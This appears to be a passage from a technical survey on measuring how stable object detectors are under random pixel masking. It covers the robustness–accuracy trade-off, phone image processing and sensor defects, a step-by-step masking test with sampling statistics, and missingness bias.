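Song and colleagues calculated these figures from their measured counts, without testing the new classifier separately. Its clean accuracy is only 1.4 points below the original ResNet's, so someone who saw only the test scores would have little reason to suspect a problem. Yet the classifier would keep its label on only about 11% of noisy photos.

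The same trick works for masking. A detector could run YOLO26 but return an empty list whenever the photo contains more than 1,000 isolated black pixels. Few ordinary photos contain that many, so its mAP would be almost the same as YOLO26's. Masking a 640 × 640 photo with black at $p = 0.01$ produces about 4,096 black pixels, most of them isolated, so the detector would return no boxes under almost every mask.

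Petersen and Zech make the same point in general terms. Even a classifier that makes the best possible prediction for every image that can occur in the data may change its answer after a small step to an image that can't occur. In a simplified version of one of their examples, each image consists of two numbers, $t$ and $s$. The right label is the sign of $t$, and $s$ is zero in all real data. A classifier that uses the sign of $t + 100s$ is then right on all real data, but at $t = 0.5$ it changes its label if $s$ moves from 0 to −0.01. Making the best possible predictions on the data rules out such changes only if the data cover every image that has a meaningful label.

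Nobody would build these classifiers on purpose, and the ordinary ResNet lost less than 5 points under the same noise. Song and colleagues attribute this to its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern that a network's design and training favour. But the test score did not guarantee such a small loss. If a good model is defined as one that is also right on masked photos, the assumption is true by definition, and a masking test helps to find out whether a detector is good in this stricter sense.

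Stability does not imply accuracy either. Like the detector that never finds anything, one that always returns a single "person" box in the centre is perfectly stable for every photo, masking rate and fill value, but its mAP would be close to zero. A stability rate is therefore only worth reporting with some evidence of accuracy.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Even if good models are stable, training a model to be stable does not always make it more accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the effect depends on the amount of training data. They used adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the small change to an image that most damages the model's prediction and then trains the model on the changed image. This improved accuracy on ordinary test images when there were few training images, especially for handwritten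 digits, but reduced it with the full training sets.

They argue that the conflict may be unavoidable, and they prove that it is in an invented task. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. Each of many weak features equals the label times a small number, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If there are 10,000 weak features and the small number is 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can give that average the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time.

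In this task, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature points to the wrong class while the weak ones still point to the right one. A classifier with an error rate of at most 1% can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the attack makes the weak ones point to the wrong class. The classifier cannot distinguish this conflict from the ordinary one, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

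Random masking causes no such conflict in this task. Setting a random 1% of the weak features to zero shrinks their average by about 1%, and the average still has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for weak features of this kind in real photos. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photo very slightly, so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training photos looked mislabelled, with an obvious dog labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these photos alone and tested it on unaltered photos with their true labels.

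When the new class was chosen at random, the fresh network correctly classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photos, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, the new class depended on the old one, so all dogs might be relabelled as cats, for example. The visible features then consistently matched a wrong class, but the network still classified 43.7% of the test photos correctly. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photos. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using such patterns, even though a small change can reverse them.

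This explains why robust training can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that robust training must do so. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that in very similar settings a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although standard training doesn't find it. Fragile features also aren't the only cause of instability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one network's weights. Fixing such a blind spot should barely reduce accuracy, since it doesn't help the network on ordinary photos.

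*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) is the main reply to the claim that the conflict is unavoidable. It measures how close images with different labels come to each other in four collections. Each distance in the table is the largest difference in any colour value between two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of a large photo collection.

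| Collection | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Usual size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicate and very noisy images. In all four collections, images with different labels are more than twice as far apart as the usual attack can move one of them. This separation allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. After any change smaller than $r$, an image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so it keeps its label. The invented task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this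 separation because its random noise makes the two classes overlap.

However, the separation holds only between images in the collections, not between all images that a person could label. When Tramèr and colleagues limited their program to changes of 0.3 per pixel, people still read 21% of the altered digits as a different digit, although the MNIST figure suggests that changes of up to about 0.37 are safe. Images with different meanings can therefore be closer together than the collection suggests. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every image in each class, so the proof shows that a good classifier exists but not how to train one.

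In practice, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues still lost accuracy on ordinary images when they trained networks to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, normal training gave 93.8% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% under attack. The training method that did best under attack gave 84.5% and 48.6%. Its accuracy under attack was 43 points higher on training images than on test images, so much of the problem was poor generalisation. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap to 26 points and raised the test scores slightly, to 84.7% and 52.3%. On SVHN, the combination came closer to being accurate on both ordinary and attacked images, with 94.1% on ordinary images, compared with 96.7% for the best normally trained network, and 62.4% under attack.

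Later work has not eliminated the loss of accuracy either. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. *Ignition Phase* (2025) still describes a drop in ordinary accuracy as common under adversarial training. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict between robustness and accuracy to shortcuts, such as a background that often appears with an object. Shortcuts raise accuracy as long as new photos resemble the training photos, but they fail when conditions change. On this view, a drop in test accuracy after robust training may partly come from losing shortcuts that would have failed under other conditions.

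The evidence is consistent with a conflict between accuracy and robustness under current training methods, but that conflict has not been proved unavoidable for photos. Most of the evidence concerns worst-case changes to the input. The results of Song and colleagues suggest that making a model robust to random changes reduces its accuracy less. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of training.

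| Training | Clean photos | Random noise up to 8 | Random noise up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 87% | 76% |
| Against a simple one-step attack | 91% | 88% | 84% |
| Against a stronger, repeated attack | 87% | 87% | 86% |

Training against the simple attack lowered accuracy on clean photos by 1 point and raised it under the heavier noise by 8 points. The network was a classifier tested with noise rather than masks, but making a detector stable under random masks may not reduce its accuracy much either.

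### Stability as a rule for data analysis

Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, argue that stability should be a minimum requirement for any conclusion drawn from data, whether or not it comes from a trained model. Every analysis involves judgement calls, such as how to turn a question into something measurable, how to clean the data and which algorithm to use. If another competent analyst could reasonably have made different choices and reached a different conclusion, the original conclusion may reflect the analyst's choices more than the world. For example, a biologist who believes that clusters in a chart represent real groups of genes should find the same clusters with any other suitable measure of similarity.

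Yu and Kumbier's version of the principle avoids both problems with the simple argument. It requires results to be stable only under "appropriate" changes, meaning those that knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose can justify. A mask that erases the only cyclist in a photo would be hard to justify if the question is whether the detector can find cyclists. Because stability is only a minimum requirement, Yu and Kumbier treat accurate prediction of new data as a separate check against reality. The detector with the constant "person" box would fail that check.

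The argument's weak point is the word "appropriate", because an analyst can make almost any result look stable by choosing mild enough changes. Yu and Kumbier therefore ask analysts to publish their reasons for each choice along with the code, so that others can dispute them. For random masking, analysts would need to explain why missing pixels are a relevant change for phone photos and why the masking rate is realistic.

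Masking also covers only a small part of what they have in mind. Many of their examples change the training data or the method and then repeat the analysis, whereas a masking test changes the input and keeps the trained model fixed. The principle still applies to masking tests. If one detector appears more stable than another when the masked pixels are black, but less stable when they have the image's mean colour, the ranking depends on the fill value and neither detector is more stable overall.

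## What happens to a phone photo before the detector sees it

Whether missing pixels are a realistic change for phone photos depends on how those photos vary naturally. Two photos of the same scene have different pixel values even if the phone stays still, because the light, the sensor and the phone's software all add small differences.

### From light to file

A phone's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, each behind a red, green or blue filter. In the usual layout, the Bayer mosaic, half of the filters are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), turns the cells' readings into a photo in a series of steps (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). The order of the steps varies between manufacturers.

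The first source of variation is the light. Photons arrive at random, so if a cell collects 1,000 of them on average, the count in any one shot will typically be off by about 32 ($\sqrt{1000}$), or 3%. This noise is worse in phones than in large cameras because phones' small apertures let in roughly a hundredth as much light. In dim scenes the phone amplifies the readings, which also amplifies the noise.

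Most phones therefore take several frames in quick succession and merge them. Google's HDR+ software merges two to eight. Averaging eight frames of a motionless scene would cut the 3% noise to about 1%. But the software has to align the frames first, and where it estimates the movement of a hand or a passing car incorrectly, it leaves ghost images or jagged edges. It also builds the photo around one frame taken close to when the user pressed the button, so two attempts at the same photo can differ by a slight shift.

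Demosaicing then estimates the two colours that each cell did not measure from nearby cells that did. Two thirds of the colour values in the photo are therefore estimates. They are accurate on smooth surfaces but much less so on fine patterns such as a distant fence, where false colours can appear and disappear as the image of the bars shifts across the sensor.

Colour processing affects the whole photo. The ISP uses the picture to estimate the colour of the light and scales red, green and blue to compensate, so a red bus driving into the frame can change the colour of everything else. It then adjusts colour and contrast to the manufacturer's taste, and these settings can differ between regions even for the same camera model.

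Noise reduction averages similar pixels, which also removes some real texture. Sharpening raises the contrast at edges and amplifies any remaining noise. Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers, lists several sharpening settings, including "off", so two apps on one phone can save different versions of the same scene.

Finally, the phone compresses the photo. The JPEG format divides it into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. A tiny change in one pixel can change how an amount is rounded, which alters the whole block. Software then shrinks the photo before detection. If a photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels becomes 640 × 480, each new pixel represents about 39 original ones. A hand movement that shifts the photo by six pixels then shifts the detector's input by about one.

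### How one bad sensor cell spreads

*Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) reviews what is known about sensor defects. The hot pixel is by far the most common. It is a cell that registers more light than it receives, and the excess grows with long exposures and high amplification. Hot pixels appear suddenly, last for the life of the sensor and do not cluster, which suggests that cosmic rays are a main cause. Cells stuck permanently at one value are so rare that several studies found none.

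Demosaicing spreads the error. Suppose a red cell reads 120 too high while the phone photographs a plain grey wall. In the simplest method, bilinear interpolation, each neighbour's missing red value is the average of the two or four nearest red cells. The errors in the red channel around the hot pixel are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 30 & 60 & 30 \\ 60 & 120 & 60 \\ 30 & 60 & 30 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One bad cell has altered nine pixels. A hot green cell would alter only five, because green cells are closer together. Its own pixel would change by 120, and the pixels above, below, left and right would change by 30 each.

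Compression can spread the damage further. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, found that two hot pixels within a 5 × 5 area can spoil a 16 × 16 area after demosaicing and JPEG compression. A 20-megapixel sensor with 128 hot pixels has a 4% chance of containing such a pair.

Phones therefore correct defects before demosaicing. The manufacturer tests each sensor and stores a map of its bad cells, and the ISP replaces their readings with values interpolated from their neighbours. Sarkar, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *FixPix* that a factory map misses defects that develop later. To catch these, some ISPs also check each photo, for example by treating a cell as defective if it has the highest or lowest value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This check fails when two bad cells are close together. It could also erase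 a real point of light that fills a single cell, such as a distant traffic light.

Even without correction, hot pixels would be far rarer than masked ones. Jöchl and Uhl give a formula for the type of sensor found in phones, which estimates the number of new defects per square millimetre per year as

$$D = 10^{-0.98}\, S^{-3.03}\, \text{ISO}^{\,0.506},$$

where $S$ is the cell width in microns and ISO is the amplification setting. A sensor of 5 × 4 mm with 1.5-micron cells would gain about 13 hot pixels a year at ISO 400. After five years it would have about 64 among 8.9 million cells, or 7 per million. Masking at $p = 0.01$ removes 10,000 per million. Jöchl and Uhl's own measurements on eight cameras only partly matched the formula, but even if it were too low by a factor of ten, masking would still be more than a hundred times as dense.

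Shrinking the photo also dilutes a defect. The errors in the red example add up to 480. If the software averages the 39 pixels that become one pixel of the detector's input, that pixel's red value rises by about 12. Masking a mid-grey pixel of the input with black lowers each of its three colour values by 128, so it matters whether a test masks pixels before or after resizing.

### The same pictures through five phones

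Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how much differences between phones affect an image classifier. They mounted a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10, an HTC Desire 10 Lifestyle and a Motorola Moto G5 facing a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone took photos in time with the display. They repeated this from five angles and took 68,125 photos in total. MobileNetV2, a small classifier suited to phones, labelled all the photos using the same parameters, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

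A picture counted as unstable if the classifier was right about at least one phone's photo of it and clearly wrong about another phone's. By this measure, 14% to 17% of the pictures were unstable, although accuracy was similar across phones, at 59% to 64%. A picture that the classifier got wrong on every phone counted as stable, even if the wrong answers differed, so the share of pictures whose label changed between phones may have been higher.

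Some of the variation occurs between photos from the same phone. The Galaxy S10 took two photos about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and they received the labels "bubble" and "water bottle". But repeat photos from one phone received different labels much less often than photos from different phones.

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one thing at a time.

| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
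|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 3 settings | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Conversion of the raw photo | ImageMagick, Adobe Photoshop | 50.0–54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 other phones | not given | 0.6% |

The last test largely rules out processors and operating systems as causes of disagreement between phones. The phones all classified the same stored pictures. The few differences in their results arose because two of the phones decoded JPEG files differently, and these differences disappeared with PNG files.

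The evidence on the other causes is weaker than it looks in the table. The percentages can't be added up or compared directly, because a picture with more versions has more chances to count as unstable. Cidon and colleagues also had to use two desktop programs in place of real ISPs, because no phone gives full access to its own. When they took raw photos on the iPhone and the Samsung and converted them all with the same program, instability fell by only 11.5% on average. If compression and ISP differences explained most of the divergence, instability should have fallen much further. They suspect that the phones had already processed the "raw" files. Differences between lenses and sensors, which they did not test separately, could also explain the small drop.

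For most unstable pictures, the classifier had low confidence in both its right and wrong answers, so a little noise could change its answer. But for a noticeable group, it was very confident about one phone's photo and unsure about the other's.

They also tried to reduce the problem by penalising the classifier during training whenever its outputs for a photo and an altered copy differed. Without this penalty, 6.6% of pictures were unstable between the Samsung and the iPhone. This fell to 4.8% when the copies had independent random noise on every pixel, and to 4.5% when they were altered in colour, brightness and compression. In a second version of the method, both kinds of copy lowered instability from 7.2% to 5.1%, and real iPhone photos lowered it to 3.9%. Random pixel noise looks little like the difference between two phones, yet training against it gave much of the benefit, so stability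 under one kind of small change can carry over to another.

### One-pixel shifts and neighbouring frames

Moving the camera very slightly can also change a prediction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) cropped a random square from each of 1,000 photos, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel and cropped again. The top label changed for 5% to 14% of the photos, depending on the network. When they instead shrank each photo, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for 11% to 29%. The second test is less realistic, but in both tests people can't see the difference between the two images.

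They trace the problem to subsampling, where a network keeps only every second result of a layer to save computation. Suppose a layer responds strongly only when a dog's nose is exactly at the centre of the patch it examines. If the network keeps only the results at even positions, moving the nose one pixel from an even position to an odd one makes the response vanish. After several such steps, only a shift by a multiple of the combined step size is sure to preserve the pattern of results. For InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, that is one shift in 60². YOLO26's coarsest grid has cells 32 pixels apart, so by the same reasoning its boxes should move exactly with the photo for only about one shift in 32², or 1,024.

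Small shifts change the labels of newer classifiers less often. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a random one-pixel shift changed the label for 5.5% of photos with the older ResNet-50 but only 2.4% with DINOv2, a newer model trained on far more images. The numbers inside DINOv2 were less stable than its labels. When Shifman and Weiss used them to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, a random one-pixel shift changed which picture was chosen 15% of the time, and 38% of photos had at least one such shift that changed it. This is relevant to detectors because some of them, including RF-DETR, are built on DINOv2.

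Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used video to test detectors directly. They chose one frame from each video, took up to ten frames before and after it, and had four people discard any that looked noticeably different. The detector test set had 1,109 chosen frames. They computed mAP on the chosen frames, and then on the neighbouring frame for each where the detector did worst.

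| Detector | mAP on chosen frames | mAP on worst neighbours | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |

When Shankar and colleagues ignored the class and scored only the boxes, mAP still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points, so the detectors were misplacing objects as well as misclassifying them. These figures are for the worst of about 20 frames, not a typical frame. An earlier study they cite used a less strict measure and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

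Training classifiers with one kind of artificial damage, such as random noise, blur or JPEG compression, did not help here. They lost 15.6 points on the worst neighbouring frames of the same set, while ordinary classifiers lost 15.0. Objects in a video also move and turn, so the benefit that Cidon and colleagues found may be limited to changes in colour and fine detail.

### Newer phones and detectors

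The newest phones that Cidon and colleagues used date from 2018 and 2019, and processing has become heavier since. According to *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test of deepfake detectors on a million phone photos, ISPs based on neural networks became a default between 2018 and 2020. At first they mostly merged frames and removed noise, but those in current flagship phones also generate texture. *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (2026) partly explains the change. As sensor cells shrink, the blur from the lens covers more of them. In its tests of telephoto cameras, conventional processing gave worse results with the smallest cells, while a neural ISP kept recovering more detail.

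Recent phones still process photos differently from one another, though the 14% to 17% found in 2021 may be too high or too low for them. *Beyond Calibration* (2025) reports significant differences between the final images of recent phones, and a large colour difference between the telephoto and main cameras of an iPhone. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), which improves the still image of short "live" photos, notes that manufacturers commonly train such models separately for each device. Its own model, trained on OPPO photos, did poorly on iPhone photos, but further training on 60 iPhone photos cut the squared error by about two thirds.

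Unstable detections remain a practical problem too. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, has a rule for "detector flicker", where the detector briefly misses an object it had already found. The rule keeps the old box for at most two missed detections, because keeping it for five or eight left outdated boxes on the screen and lowered accuracy. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview that extends to YOLO27, says that detecting blurred or partly hidden objects frame by frame can give unstable results.

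### What random masking resembles

Random pixel masking changes some pixels drastically and independently, and leaves the rest unchanged. Its closest natural equivalents are isolated sensor defects and impulse noise, in which random pixels jump to an extreme value. But a hot pixel differs from a masked one: it is too bright rather than black, usually affects one colour most, and stays in the same place from photo to photo, while each new mask hits different pixels. Phones also repair most defects before anyone sees them. The simulated dead pixels used in some detector experiments resemble masking more closely than anything in an ordinary phone photo.

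Masking adds thousands of sharp dots to an image, but most of the variation in phone photos has a different structure. Random variation in the light changes almost every pixel a little. Colour processing shifts all pixels of a similar colour together, compression alters whole blocks of pixels, and blur removes fine detail. A detector could ignore the dots and still miss a bicycle blurred by a shaking phone, or the other way round.

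Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, looks more like masking because it also removes pixels, but it removes them in one connected area. Masking a 640 × 640 photo at $p = 0.01$ removes about 4,096 pixels and leaves roughly 99% of a 32-pixel-wide cup visible. A hand that covers a 64 × 64 square removes the same number and can hide the whole cup.

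## How to test a detector by masking random pixels

A masking test sets random pixels to a fill value in copies of a photo, then compares the boxes a detector returns for the copies with those it returns for the original. The photo needs no labels, because the detector's output on the original serves as the reference.

### The procedure

For one photo, the steps are:

1. Shrink the photo to the size the detector expects. Keep it in a lossless format such as PNG, since JPEG compression would smear each masked pixel over its block.
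2. Run the detector and store its boxes. Run it again on the same file to check that the two lists agree.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
4. Choose a masking rate $p$ and give the fill value to every pixel whose number is below $p$, replacing its red, green and blue values together.
5. Run the detector on the masked copy with the same confidence threshold and other settings.
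6. Match the new boxes one-to-one with the stored ones. Record each lost box, each new box, each change of class and the IoU of each matched pair.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the other masking rates, using the same random numbers.
8. Go back to step 3 and draw new numbers, until every rate has had, say, 100 masks.
9. For each rate, work out the share of masks under which the boxes met the stability criterion, and plot it against the masking rate.

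Because step 7 reuses the random numbers, any pixel masked at 1% is also masked at 3%. A tester can then follow one box as the masking rate rises and note the rate at which it disappears. Spacing the rates by ratio (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%) makes sense because adding about one percentage point multiplies the number of masked pixels by ten at 0.1% but barely changes it at 29%.

Step 6 includes new boxes because noise can also add detections. *Differences in Detection* (2026) compares the output of one detector, Mask R-CNN, on COCO photos with and without added noise. The detector located some labelled objects only in the noisy version. If a detector loses two cups under a mask and finds two others, the number of boxes stays the same, although half the list may have changed.

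The closest public code to this test is in a guide for NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, a software library for testing vision models. The code turns random pixels white in 26 drone photos, at five rates from 0 to 50%, and runs a YOLO detector on the results. It uses one mask per photo at each rate and scores the detector's boxes against human labels. Anyone adapting it would need to replace the labels with the detector's output on the unmasked photos, draw many masks per photo at each rate, and add rates below 12.5%, the lowest one above zero. The plotting code also needs correcting because it puts the settings of a separate blur test on the horizontal axis of the white-pixel curve.

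### How much a mask changes the photo

Let $x_i$ be the colour of pixel $i$ and $c$ the fill value, each a set of three numbers. Let $m_i$ be 0 if the mask covers the pixel, which happens with probability $p$, and 1 if it doesn't. The masked photo is then

$$\tilde x_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,c.$$

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to explain the predictions of image classifiers. In that paper, $m$ can be any value between 0 and 1, so it can also fade a region towards the fill value.

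A pixel outside the mask adds nothing to the distance between the two photos, and a masked pixel adds $\|x_i-c\|^2$ to the squared distance. Each pixel has probability $p$ of being in the mask, so the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde x-x\|^2 = p\sum_i \|x_i-c\|^2.$$

With black fill, $c$ is zero and the sum is the squared length of the photo. The typical relative change is therefore $\sqrt p$, which is 10% at a masking rate of 1%.

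The distance between the original and masked photo hardly varies between masks at the same rate. In a uniform photo of 640 × 640 pixels, it depends only on how many pixels are masked. At a rate of $p = 0.01$, a mask covers 4,096 pixels on average with a standard deviation of 64, so the distance typically varies by less than 1%. Two masks at the same rate therefore change the photo by about the same amount, and if only one of them breaks a detection, it does so because of which pixels it masks.

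For other fill values, the sum splits into two parts. If $\bar x$ is the photo's mean colour and $n$ its number of pixels,

$$\sum_i \|x_i-c\|^2 = \sum_i \|x_i-\bar x\|^2 + n\,\|\bar x-c\|^2.$$

The second part is zero when the fill value is the mean colour, so no other single colour gives a smaller distance. For example, if a photo's colour values average 120 with a standard deviation of 60, masking 1% of its pixels changes it by 10% with black, 11% with white and 4.5% with the mean colour. This doesn't mean that mean-colour masking is half as disruptive, because the distance averages over differences between individual pixels. A mid-grey dot is almost invisible on a road but stands out on a white plate.

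Masking also affects a larger share of the first layer's calculations than of the pixels, because this layer typically combines pixels in small windows. At a masking rate of $p$, a window of 3 × 3 pixels contains at least one masked pixel with probability $1-(1-p)^9$. This is 8.6% at a masking rate of 1% and 61% at a rate of 10%.

### Masking before or after shrinking

A 12-megapixel phone photo measures 4032 × 3024 pixels. If software shrinks it to 640 × 480 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 40 old ones (6.3 × 6.3).

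Consider a patch of uniform brightness $v$ and black fill. If the mask comes first, each new pixel is $v$ times the share of its $k \approx 40$ source pixels that the mask missed. Its mean and standard deviation are

$$(1-p)\,v \quad\text{and}\quad v\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, masking before shrinking darkens the patch by an average of 10% and adds noise of about 5%. Masking after shrinking darkens it by the same average amount, but the noise is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}$, or 30%. For a patch with a brightness of 200, masking first leaves nearly all the pixels between 160 and 200, while masking afterwards leaves nine in ten at exactly 200 and turns the rest black.

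Raising the masking rate doesn't close the gap. The noise from masking peaks at about 8%, when half the source pixels are black, but by then the patch is also half as bright. Masking the full-size photo therefore mostly tests whether the detector tolerates a dimmer picture, and a high stability rate would be weak evidence that it copes with missing pixels.

The result also depends on the resizing function. Some functions read only the few source pixels nearest to each new position, even when they shrink a photo a lot. The noise would be 15% with four source pixels of equal weight and the full 30% with only one, as if the tester had masked the photo after resizing it. Two testers with the same photo, masking rate and detector could therefore get different stability rates because they used different software.

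A test of whether a detector tolerates missing input values should apply the mask after shrinking the photo, so that $p$ refers to the pixels the detector receives. If the software then pads the photo to a square, the mask should not cover the padding. Masking before shrinking is only appropriate for imitating sensor faults, and a realistic imitation would also have to include the phone's own repairs and colour processing.

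### How many masks and photos

If a photo's boxes stay stable under 95 of 100 masks, the standard error of the estimated stability rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of masks, reducing it to half a point would take about 1,900 masks.

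This formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives an error of zero. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance that all 100 masks leave the boxes stable is $(1-f)^{100}$. At $f = 0.03$ that chance is about 5%, so seeing no failures in 100 masks is compatible with a failure rate near 3%. For $N$ masks without a failure, the failure rate that gives the same 5% chance is roughly $3/N$.

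Adding photos usually helps more than adding masks per photo when estimating a detector's stability on phone photos in general. Suppose stability rates average 95% across photos, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing 50 photos with 100 masks each takes 5,000 masked runs and gives an average with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing 500 photos with 10 masks each takes the same number of runs and cuts the standard error to about 0.5 points. Treating the runs from the 50-photo test as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 points, which is far too small, because 100 masks on one photo mostly provide information about that photo.

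A comparison of two detectors should use the same masks for both. Suppose detector A fails under 5 of 100 masks and detector B under 10. If each detector gets its own masks, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is 3.7 percentage points. With shared masks, it drops to 2.2 points if B fails under every mask that makes A fail, because masks that make both fail no longer add noise to the comparison.

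### Missing information or unfamiliar dots

The main objection to masking tests is that the masked photos don't look like anything in the training data. If a box disappears, the masking may have removed information the detector needed, or the dots themselves may have interfered with detection. Researchers call the distortion caused by the replacement pixels "missingness bias".

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blackening squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ordinary photos and classifying the results with ResNet-50. The network labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares they blackened. When they hid a random half of each of 10,000 photos, the labels were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Scattered black squares look a bit like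 a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask. Its labels also changed quickly when they hid the least relevant squares first.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blackened squares of each photo in stages until nothing remained, and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all the stages. The average was 34% when they hid the most important squares first and 18% when they hid squares in random order. This suggests that lost information is not the main problem, since hiding the most important squares first should then do the most damage. The important squares tend to form one connected area, which looks less like a maze than randomly scattered squares do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also explains that random removal may add information that confuses the model.

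The closest evidence on random pixel masking comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with the mean colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes. New copies of the network trained from scratch on photos masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information for a fairly accurate classifier, and most of the original network's drop occurred because it had not been trained on such images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also separates the effect of lost information from that of the unfamiliar look of isolated replaced pixels, and concludes that both lower the scores.

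A masking rate of 90% is far higher than a phone user would encounter, and the balance between the two causes could be different at 1%. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report that the severity of the bias correlates strongly with the share of the input that is missing. This suggests that the bias is less severe at low rates, though their image tests masked large blocks of medical scans rather than single pixels.

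Despite this objection, the test still works as a measure of stability under black dots, because missing a plainly visible bicycle is a mistake whatever the cause. But the objection matters when someone uses the result to predict how the detector will do on ordinary phone photos, which have no such dots, or to argue that one detector needs more of the picture than another.

### Telling the two causes apart

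The simplest way to tell whether a detector fails because of missing information or because of the fill colour is to run the same masks with several fill values. Any fill that ignores a pixel's original colour removes the same information. Suppose a mask breaks a detection with black fill, but the detection survives when each hole gets the average colour of its neighbours. Anyone who can see where the holes are could compute the second image from the first, so missing information can't explain the failure, and the black pixels must have caused it.

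Testing with several plain colours is not enough to remove the bias that masking introduces. Jain and colleagues got similar results with black, the mean colour of the training photos, one random colour per image and a different random colour for each pixel. Blurring the hidden regions reduced the bias, but a blurred region still shows roughly what was there. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, propose filling each pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise, which makes the mask hard to spot.

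They hid the mask for a different reason, though. They study masks that follow the parts of a photo that matter to a model, and the shape of such a mask can reveal the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that their method does not by itself remove this sensitivity to mask shape. Random pixel masks avoid the problem because they are chosen independently of the photo, so they carry no information about what it contains. They can still make the photo look strange.

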